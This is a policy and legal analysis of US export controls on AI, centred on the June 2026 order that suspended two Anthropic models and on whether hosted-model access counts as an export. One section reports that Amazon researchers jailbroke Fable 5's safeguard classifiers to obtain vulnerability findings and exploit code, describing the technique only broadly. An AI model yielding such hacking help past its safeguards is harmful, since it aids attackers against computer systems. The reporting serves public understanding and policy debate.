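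These conditions came with the license exception, so they applied only to exported weights. A company that kept its only copy in Virginia did not have to meet them. The main target for a foreign intelligence service is presumably the developer's own network, where researchers use the weights every day. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, describes 38 ways to attack such a developer, including bribery and the use of unknown software flaws. An export rule can do little about most of them. A security law for developers would protect the original copy as well as any copies abroad.

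### How the rule ended

Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply the rule in the meantime. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would hold back American innovation, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Kharon, a sanctions and trade risk research company, also quotes a complaint that the rule had reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

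These reasons fit the chip provisions much better than the part on weights. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes a middle tier of countries, neither close allies nor embargoed, whose chip imports BIS would have capped. Nvidia, which sells chips rather than models, opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The European Commission was also concerned about chips, and objected because the rule treated 17 of the EU's 27 members less favorably than the rest.

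The part on weights would have cost industry less. BIS noted that developers of the most advanced closed models already guarded their weights closely. These developers could have kept selling foreign customers access over the internet. The control would mainly have hurt banks and ministries outside the listed places that wanted to run a model on their own machines for secrecy, and the companies hoping to supply them. Because the control mostly prohibited things developers were not doing, its benefits would probably have been modest too.

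BIS promised a simpler replacement, but the old rule formally remained in place for another 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the announcement. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (May 2026) concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the blanket decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that the announcement was only a first step. The situation was risky for developers, since a later administration might have taken a different view of weights they had sent abroad in the meantime.

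BIS finally removed the rule in November 2026, in the same document that restricted remote access to chips. Entry 4E091 was therefore still on the control list in June, when the government decided to restrict foreign use of two Anthropic models. The entry did not help with this because it covered the export of weights, and Anthropic's foreign customers had never received any.

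## What happened when the United States put two hosted models under export control?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. By the night of June 12 it had switched off both models for all customers worldwide, because the Commerce Department had forbidden it to let foreigners use them without a license. The control lasted 18 days. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first time the government enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

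Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable to the public with its strongest safeguards yet, especially against hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to some members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend computer systems. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. The safety of the public release therefore depended on how hard these safeguards were to get around.

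### From a bug report to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

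On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. customers had lost access to Fable.

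The letter required a license to export, reexport or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). It also covered deemed exports, so the requirement extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees in California. Lutnick cited a rule against military-intelligence uses in a short list of countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on such grounds. Lawyers dispute whether a customer's use of a hosted model is an export.

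### Two accounts of the flaw

The government's account came mainly from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still advised the president. He wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein, and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. The Tom's Hardware article *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that he called the control a reluctant step and wanted to lift it once Anthropic patched the flaw.

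Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening as the shutdown, describes the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also said it had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order, and found that other public models could do the same things.

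Anthropic later repeated Amazon's tests on other models, and many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration of an attack, including Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, a license requirement could not have kept these particular results from China.

The tests are good evidence about what Amazon demonstrated, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked in Fable, which is far better at hacking than Haiku 4.5. An official who learned within days of the release that outsiders had got past the safeguards could reasonably worry about their next attempt. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. It also says no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking tasks.

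The government has published no technical evidence to the contrary. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that, when asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have reached that view only after the letter, but it is still hard to reconcile with an emergency that could not wait until Monday.

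Both sides agree that Anthropic did not withdraw the models when officials asked. On the published evidence, Anthropic's account of the flaw is more convincing. Its refusal is harder to judge because nobody has released a record of what officials told the company that day. Suspending Fable for a weekend would probably have harmed the company less than the 18 days offline did, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

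Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export control, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But less than two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model. So the worry about hacking was probably real, even if the earlier quarrel made harsh treatment more likely.

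### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic chose to cut off all users, although the letter did not forbid Americans in the United States to use Fable. The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A willful violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can fine companies even for accidental violations.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 without a license | Who had Fable 5 | Who had Mythos 5 |
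|---|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | All of Anthropic's customers | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12–26 | U.S. citizens, permanent residents and protected groups, inside the United States | Nobody | Nobody |
| June 26–30 | The same groups | Nobody | Approved American organizations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From July 1 | All of Anthropic's customers | The public | Approved American organizations, with more partners under discussion |

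The government may not have minded this result. Before the letter, officials had asked Anthropic to take the models down rather than exclude foreigners. Export law gives Commerce no general power to stop Americans from using an American product at home. But requiring a license for all foreigners, with no time to separate them from other users, had much the same effect.

### Could identity checks have made it narrower?

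With more time, Anthropic could have checked who its users were. Banks verify new customers online within minutes, and since 2025 OpenAI has asked organizations for a government ID before giving them API access to certain models. But these checks don't establish legal status, which the letter made a condition of access. A driver's license would not have been enough, since states also issue them to foreign students and workers. Most users would have needed a passport, a green card or a birth certificate, and only about half of Americans have a passport.

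Anthropic would have had to check location as well. The letter required a license for exports to any destination, so if using Fable counts as an export, an American citizen using it in Paris also needed a license. Users can hide their location with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country.

Business accounts are harder still to check. A software company in Ohio may send questions from 50,000 of its users through a single account, and Anthropic deals only with the company. Anthropic would have had to trust the company to check every user, and the company might have had only their email addresses. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls on nationality.

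Amazon already does this for a smaller group. It runs a separate part of its cloud for American agencies and contractors with sensitive data, and the people who hold the main accounts must be able to confirm that they are US persons. Anthropic could probably have built something similar for large American organizations within weeks, but not within hours.

Identity checks would not have helped customers abroad, and they would have done little to stop the military intelligence services that Lutnick's letter was about. Chinese developers had already opened tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts despite Anthropic's ban on customers in China. An intelligence service can also pay an American to open an account and pass the check. Such checks most reliably exclude foreigners who are honest about their nationality.

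Two weeks after the shutdown, Commerce partly lifted the control on Mythos 5. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick exempted the model for a list of named organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic no longer had to ask anyone's nationality, because working for a listed organization was enough. Mythos came back before Fable, although it has fewer safeguards, because its users were few and known. A government can vet organizations one by one, but not the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic said it had deployed Fable.

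### What customers and defenders lost

The damage was limited for most customers. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online. Fable had been out for only three days, so few companies could have rebuilt their products around it. The same order against a model that businesses had relied on for a year would have been much more disruptive.

Those who had already switched were in an awkward position. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) explains that ordinary contracts typically offer credits for short outages and a right to terminate for long ones, but 18 days fell between the two. The law firm advises companies to make their suppliers responsible for having a substitute model ready. Anthropic also lost business, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, because paying customers had to turn to competitors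 while its best model was unavailable.

The loss was more serious for defenders. Glasswing partners used Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did, and for two weeks none of them had it. Axios reports that the shutdown also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. The June 26 exemption covered American organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for international partners when Commerce lifted the controls. Attackers could still use any other model. Spencer Fane, which represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order, notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

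The order also made the safeguards harder to fix. Rozenshtein warned that its ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed for the work. Commerce left the ban in place for two weeks.

### The terms of the return

Anthropic fixed the flaw by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable. The classifier also blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming more often than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of worse performance within days of the model's return.

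The repair was much more precise than the license requirement. It blocked one kind of request from everybody, American or foreign, and left the rest of the model available. The government was worried about a particular use of the model, and nationality had been a poor proxy for that use.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions Anthropic agreed to: looking for security risks and addressing them, reporting malicious activity to the government, and cooperating on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce can reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

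The condition on future models has little to do with Amazon's report. The government used a dispute over one jailbreak to gain a say in how Anthropic releases later products. Anthropic may not have seen this as a large concession, since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years and said it wanted binding rules for the whole industry. In its announcement, it promised government evaluators early access and a "significant" amount of computing power for their tests. But Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for a new license requirement and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

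### OpenAI's limited release

In late June, the government restricted another model without sending an export control letter. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed, and from June 26 it shared customers' names with the government and received feedback. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that approval would come "on a customer by customer basis".

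OpenAI could legally have refused the request to limit its release. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI contrasted its voluntary release with Anthropic's case, while saying that such a process should not become the long-term default. An executive order of June 2 had asked agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing new models, and Spencer Fane notes that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

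Refusing would have been risky in practice. Anthropic had turned down a similar request two weeks earlier and lost its two best models within hours. Kessler made the connection in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after what it called a green light from the government. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). The delay lasted 13 days, and no customer lost a service they were already using, which is an advantage of raising concerns before a release. The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot tell which customers the government turned down, or why.

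BIS has not added hosted models to the Commerce Control List since then. It sends letters like the one Anthropic received privately, so nobody outside the government can be sure whether other developers have received them. The public learned of the June letter because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg published it. Another shutdown of a popular model would be hard to hide, but a letter about an unreleased model or a few foreign customers could easily stay secret.

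### Congress and the courts

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks what evidence Commerce had of a military-intelligence risk, what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and whether models that remained on sale had the same abilities. It also asks whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and the public, as the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. The members requested answers by June 26.

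Kessler said at the July hearing that there had been no interagency review and that BIS did not need one for an "is informed" letter. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy would have taken part in reviewing an ordinary license application. BIS can act within hours partly because it skips that review, but skipping it also removes a chance for officials outside Commerce to notice that a rule is too broad.

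Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with developers who work from Canada, had been using Fable. On June 23 it sued in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no entry on the control list covers access to cloud-hosted models. Congress exempted BIS's work under the 2018 act from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so Legion had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

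Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the suit before a court ruled, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic did get a ruling in its case over the Pentagon's supply chain label, which it filed in March. On August 27, a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing the government's views on AI, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. That ruling concerned a different measure under a different law, so it does not show that the export control was illegal.

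A judge can temporarily block an order within days, and Legion had signaled that it would ask for such a block. But a full ruling takes months, so the government can shut down a model, obtain concessions and lift the order before a court decides whether it was lawful. A request like the one to OpenAI is even harder to challenge, because there is no order for a judge to cancel. No court has ruled on whether Anthropic exports anything when a developer in Canada asks Fable a question.

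## Is a foreign customer's use of a hosted model an export?

A foreign customer's use of a hosted model was probably not an export under the regulations in force when Commerce wrote to Anthropic. A developer in Canada who asks Fable a question gets an answer, while the model stays on the server. In opinions going back to 2009, BIS told cloud companies that serving foreign customers in this way exports neither the computer nor the software. Commerce took the opposite position in June 2026 without changing the regulations. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce's reasoning could apply to any company that sells AI products online, especially tools that find software flaws.

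### BIS's opinions on cloud computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) first took up the question for a company that rented out computing capacity over a network. It concluded that the service was outside the EAR because the provider shipped no commodity, software or technology to the customer, and that the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. The EAR could apply to any program the provider sent customers to install, and to any unpublished manuals or consulting advice it gave them on using the system.

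BIS named two exceptions. An American provider needs a license if it knows its service will directly assist certain work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons. Treasury sanctions may also forbid serving some customers.

In a second opinion, issued in 2011, BIS concluded that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licenses for its own foreign IT staff. Nixon Peabody (2011) cautioned that the opinions covered few situations and left the user of the service responsible for compliance.

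The third opinion covers the service most like a chatbot. A company planned an online store whose customers would use programs on an American server instead of downloading them. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS reasoned that the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so nobody exports the software. The programs included encryption software that normally needed a license for export to some foreign governments. BIS saw no basis for requiring a license when those governments only used the software online.

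The lawyer Thomas DeButts wrote that this opinion completed BIS's account of how providers could legally serve customers abroad without export licenses (DeButts 2014, which also summarizes the earlier two opinions). Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on all three, which are still on BIS's website. But BIS limited each opinion to the facts before it, and in 2014 it added that "there may be export of technology in this context" without explaining when.

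### What counts as an export or a release

The definition of "export" that BIS adopted in 2016, section 734.13, covers both transmission out of the United States and "deemed exports" to foreign persons inside it. For use of a hosted model to count as an export, the first part would have to cover a Fable customer in Toronto, and the second a Canadian student using the model in Texas.

When a customer in Toronto asks a hosted model a question, the text of the answer leaves the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, information that does not meet the definition of technology is not subject to those regulations. An explanation of Canadian tax law does not meet that definition, regardless of how capable the model is. To treat the customer's use as an export, Commerce therefore has to argue either that some answers contain technology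 or that the customer somehow receives the model itself.

Commerce has to show that using Fable reveals technology or source code to the student in Texas. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Seeing a machine, for example, does not necessarily teach a visitor how to build one. Similarly, a student who uses Fable every day learns almost nothing about how to make it, even though she learns a great deal about how it behaves.

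In the same document, BIS wrote that the EAR do not control services as such, apart from the weapons exception and a ban on servicing items involved in a violation. The State Department's weapons rules do cover services. Akin Gump's *Export Control Reform Offers Revisions to Key Terms* also found that BIS went much further than the State Department in saying that potential access does not count as a release, although both agencies used the same definition.

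Two details of the regulations also favor Anthropic. The deemed-export rule does not cover machine-readable object code, so a company may let a foreign employee in the United States run a controlled program without a license. BIS defined "export" to include making software available for transfer abroad over the internet, but only for encryption software, and even that rule concerns people who obtain a copy.

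The following table applies these provisions to four cases.

| Case | What moves | Provision that could apply | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign firm downloads a closed model's weights from an American server | The file | § 734.13(a)(1), transmission out of the United States | Settled: this is an export, though not every export needs a license |
| A foreign firm rents chips | Programs and data in, results out | None for the rental itself; § 744.24 for chips in data centers abroad; § 744.6 for weapons work | Largely settled for the rental; lawyers dispute some of BIS's claims about the chips |
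| A foreign firm calls a hosted model | Questions in, answers out | § 734.13(a)(1), if an answer contains technology or if access counts as sending the model | Unsettled: BIS's opinions point one way and the June 2026 letter the other |
| A developer in California employs a foreign engineer who can read the weights | Nothing leaves the country | § 734.13(a)(2), deemed export | Probably a deemed export once she opens the file |

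The fourth case depends on how the law classifies weights. BIS listed them as technology in January 2025, and both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay treat them that way. One could also argue that they resemble object code, since a computer executes them and nobody can understand a model by reading trillions of numbers. In that case, the developer would not need a license for the engineer. BIS rejected that view when it wrote the weights rule, but it has since deleted the entry, so the regulations no longer classify weights by name. Permission to open the file is not in itself a release, but a developer that gives someone a password, knowing she will use it to obtain controlled technology, needs the same license as if it had handed over the technology.

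The server's location also matters. If Anthropic copies Fable's weights to a data center in Japan, it exports them, and BIS could make a license conditional on who uses the model there. If the weights stay on a server in Virginia, BIS has no such license to put conditions on. BIS has long set such conditions for hardware. Its 2009 opinion mentions a license exception for powerful computers that barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them even remotely.

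### The two provisions behind the June letter

Lutnick cited two provisions that give Commerce power over exports, but neither expands what counts as an export. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for particular exports, reexports or transfers of items subject to the EAR. BIS can do this only if it sees an unacceptable risk that the items will go to military-intelligence services, or be used for military intelligence, in countries such as China and Russia. The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce set interim controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security.

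Mayer Brown accepts that the two models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some basis. The letter's coverage of every foreigner worldwide is harder to justify. "Is informed" letters are an ordinary tool, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but they usually concern sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to specific parties.

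The government's best defense is that anyone can use a hosted service under a false name. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account as a Danish student, so a list of forbidden countries would not keep him out. Chinese developers had already reached Claude this way, and Lutnick referred to "diversion risks" in later letters. This is a reasonable argument for restricting customers in friendly countries, but it hardly explains why Anthropic needed a license for its own Canadian engineers, whom it could easily identify.

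The power over emerging technologies in section 4817 has a procedural problem, because that section itself requires consultation with other agencies and the public, as House members argue in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office. Kessler responds that an "is informed" letter needs no interagency review. That may be true under section 744.22, but it does not answer the objection about section 4817.

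Mayer Brown also points out that the January 2025 rule covered weights, whereas Lutnick wrote of "the Mythos or Fable models". If the models are technology in the legal sense, they must be necessary for some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. Commerce could have temporarily listed the models on the control list under 0Y521, a category for items it has not yet classified. Other developers could at least learn from a public entry which abilities worried the government, but the entry would not make a customer's question to a model an export.

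### Weights, outputs or access

Three days after the shutdown, before the letter became public, Rozenshtein set out three ways to read the order. He called the legal framework plausible on its face, but only one of his readings would support an order as broad as Lutnick's.

On the first reading, the order controls the weights. This reading fits the regulations best, but ordinary customers never receive weights, so the order would mainly affect foreign employees. On the second, the order controls dangerous outputs, since an answer that helps someone build or use controlled hacking software may count as "technology" under the regulations. A government that wanted to stop such answers could justify blocking all foreigners only as a precaution, if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do this.

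The third reading is that the order controls any use of the running model. Rozenshtein doubts that remote use is an export, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreign access to hosted software. But the text Bloomberg published supports the third reading, because Lutnick required a license for the models themselves and for any foreign person.

Harvard Law Review argues against the third reading. In its view, a release means handing over something that embodies the technology, usually source code, and a Fable customer gets only a reply. The government's most natural counterargument is that distillation turns access into a slow release of the model. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to object code, from which a skilled engineer can recover source code with much effort. BIS still excludes object code from deemed exports, so it would be odd to treat chatbot access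 more strictly.

The comparison works for the student in Texas but not for the customer in Toronto, because sending object code out of the country is an export. The risk of distillation is also not always "theoretical", as Alibaba's campaign against Claude shows. Still, Alibaba did not receive Claude's weights, only material for training a different model with some of the same abilities. Even if a court accepted the distillation argument, that argument would justify a license requirement only for customers who copy on a large scale, not for a Canadian legal software company that uses Fable to write code.

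### The best argument for the government

An American specialist who answers a Chinese engineer's emailed question with unpublished instructions for improving a controlled chipmaking process has exported technology. If Fable generated the same instructions, the fact that a machine wrote them seems a weak reason to exempt Anthropic from needing a license. BIS's opinions are consistent with this argument. In 2009 BIS treated consulting advice as something a cloud provider could export, and in 2014 it said that technology might leave the country even though the software did not.

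Hosted models also differ from the services in those opinions. The customers of the 2009 cloud provider ran their own programs, which the provider could not see. Anthropic supplies the model that produces the answers, and it runs filters that inspect both requests and answers. BIS could therefore distinguish a hosted model from rented computing without contradicting its earlier opinions.

But this argument covers only answers that contain controlled technology. To justify a license for every conversation, Commerce must also argue that any foreign customer might obtain such an answer, and BIS decided in 2016 that potential access is not a release. Loveless presents a sweeping order as a precaution that lets the government stop the deemed exports first and settle the technical merits later. That is sensible advice for an agency that already has the power to stop a transaction, but the need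 for caution does not give an agency that power.

The government could base a different argument on a December 2024 provision, section 734.19(b), which gives "software keys" that let users run a program the same classification as the program. Neither Rozenshtein nor the Harvard Law Review discusses this argument. A business customer of Anthropic receives an API key, a string of characters that lets its own software call the model. If Fable needs a license, a literal reading of the provision might mean that its key does too. But the provision also describes the key as accompanying software that the seller has exported. This suggests that BIS had in mind programs already on the customer's machine, and an API customer has no copy of the model.

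The 2018 act gives BIS more room to define "export" broadly than BIS's own regulations do. The act says that "export" *includes* transmission out of the country in any manner and release to a foreign person at home, while the regulations say that it *means* those things. BIS could not change the regulations with its June letter, because it cannot amend a regulation by writing to one company. A new regulation covering remote use would therefore have a better chance in court than the letter did, although judges might still find that the ordinary meaning of "export" does not cover remote use.

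Judges would probably defer less to the government's interpretation than they once did. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), it limited deference to an agency's reading of its own regulations, especially when a new reading takes people by surprise. Commerce's reading of "release" contradicts what BIS told companies for years, so judges would be unlikely to defer to it.

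Courts can rule differently in national security cases. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautioned that courts give the government leeway in such cases, and cited the Pentagon's supply chain label for Anthropic, which had survived despite confident predictions of its defeat. A judge ruled against the Pentagon two months later. The general caution is still sound, since a court may defer to officials on how dangerous a model is even if it does not defer to them on what "export" means.

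Commerce has not given up its position. In a June 26 letter quoted by Reddie, it exempted selected partners from needing a license "to export, reexport, or in-country transfer" Mythos, although those partners used the model online. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited a new evaluation of diversion risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not concede in the quoted statement that Commerce lacked authority.

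BIS had a narrower tool in Section 744.6, which restricts what American people and companies do, even if they export nothing. Since 2021 it has covered support for military-intelligence services in listed countries, so Anthropic would already violate it by knowingly serving such an agency without a license. BIS can also send letters under this section about activities that pose a risk. Such a letter would have avoided the dispute about exports, but BIS would have had to explain how serving a hospital in Denmark might support Chinese military intelligence. Having to explain this might have kept the order narrower.

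### Would sanctions law work better?

Sanctions can cover services directly, so the government would not need to classify a hosted model's answer as an export. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare a national emergency and restrict dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, administers most of these restrictions. The Harvard Law Review notes that OFAC's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services. An order that forbade American companies to serve named Chinese intelligence units and their suppliers would have a fairly strong legal basis.

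A ban on all foreigners would not fit IEEPA, which is meant for threats that come largely from abroad, because it is hard to describe Canadian programmers as such a threat. The Harvard Law Review also considers Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign threats to American information technology. That order deals with imports and particular foreign adversaries, so it is a poor fit for exports to the whole world. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

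IEEPA also contains an exemption, the Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and later broadened. It bars the president from using the act to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and news feeds. In 2020 two federal judges relied on it to block restrictions on TikTok, because the app carried its users' videos and other expression.

Fable's answers are mostly text, which gives Anthropic's customers a plausible claim to the same protection. But OFAC's rules generally protect only materials that already exist when the parties make their deal, and a chatbot writes each answer after the customer asks for it. The claim is even weaker when the model works as an agent, for instance by logging into a server and changing its settings. A court might well protect a published collection of Fable's essays but not live access to Fable.

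IEEPA's exemption for informational materials appears to limit Commerce too. The Harvard Law Review describes the exemption as a limit that the EAR lack, but the 2018 act bars export controls on items protected by IEEPA's exemptions (50 U.S.C. 4813(b)). Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit that Fable and its outputs were informational materials, but no judge ruled on the point. Under either law, the government may have to explain why a chatbot's answer should be treated differently from a book.

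### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would remove most of the doubt about hosted models, although its supporters spoke mainly about chips. The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would leave the definition of "export" alone and add remote access to the 2018 act as a separate activity that Commerce may license. Remote access would mean

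- access by a foreign person to an item subject to American jurisdiction,
- through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud service,
- from somewhere other than the item's physical location,
- if the secretary of commerce determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

A hosted model fits this wording. An item can be software or technology as well as a chip, and items inside the United States are generally subject to the EAR. A customer in Shanghai who uses Fable on a server in Virginia accesses such an item over the internet. Anthropic could reply that the customer has access only to the model's answers, not to the model. That argument would be hard to win because the secretary's finding concerns the "use" of the item, and people normally use a chatbot by asking it questions.

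The definition does not require anyone to cross a border. A Canadian student in Austin who uses a model hosted in Virginia is also a foreign person in a different place from the item. The bill could therefore support an order almost as broad as Lutnick's, one that also covers foreigners inside the United States. It might cover Anthropic's foreign employees when they work on a model from their desks, because the server is usually in another building.

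House members had narrower uses in mind. In the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Bill Huizenga summed up the purpose for chips: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Representative Michael Baumgartner gave the example of a Chinese firm renting advanced chips in an overseas data center. He also mentioned access to tools for offensive cyber operations, which resembles the government's later complaint about Fable. He said the bill defined remote access as access by people from countries such as China and Russia, but the text the House passed covers foreign persons from anywhere.

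Under the bill, no model would need a license until BIS wrote a rule or sent a letter requiring one. One amendment adds remote access to the provision of the 2018 act under which BIS tells individual companies that they need a license. BIS could then repeat the June order by the same method, with a much better legal basis. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval. The bill sets no standard of evidence for finding a "serious risk" and gives the company no right to a hearing, but it extends the 2018 act's protection for informational materials to remote access.

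Opponents of the June letter also use the bill as evidence about current law. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both argue that the House would not have needed to grant this power if BIS already had it. Representative Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" under current laws and regulations. Courts usually give little weight to a bill that only one chamber has passed, and legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims. But Lawler's view matches what BIS had been telling companies since 2009, and that history is stronger evidence than the bill alone.

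The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* lists a companion bill that Senator David McCormick had introduced there in December 2025. The House bill was still in committee in August 2026, according to Policy Soup's *Remote Access Security Act*. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

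## Could controls depend on what a model can do or what it produces?

A company whose chatbot gives a foreign engineer unpublished instructions for making an export-controlled item may well have exported technology, even if serving foreign customers is not an export in itself. A rule about outputs would control such answers. A rule about abilities would apply earlier, once a test showed that a model could help with something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. Both rules target the danger more directly than a rule about chips or weights would, but they work only if someone can reliably recognize it.

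### When an answer counts as controlled information

The EAR define technology by its content, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) define "technical data" the same way. According to eCFR's *Technical data*, the term includes information required to design, produce, operate, repair or modify a defense article. Neither definition depends on who or what wrote the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* therefore concludes that a model's answer can require a license, just as an engineer's drawing can.

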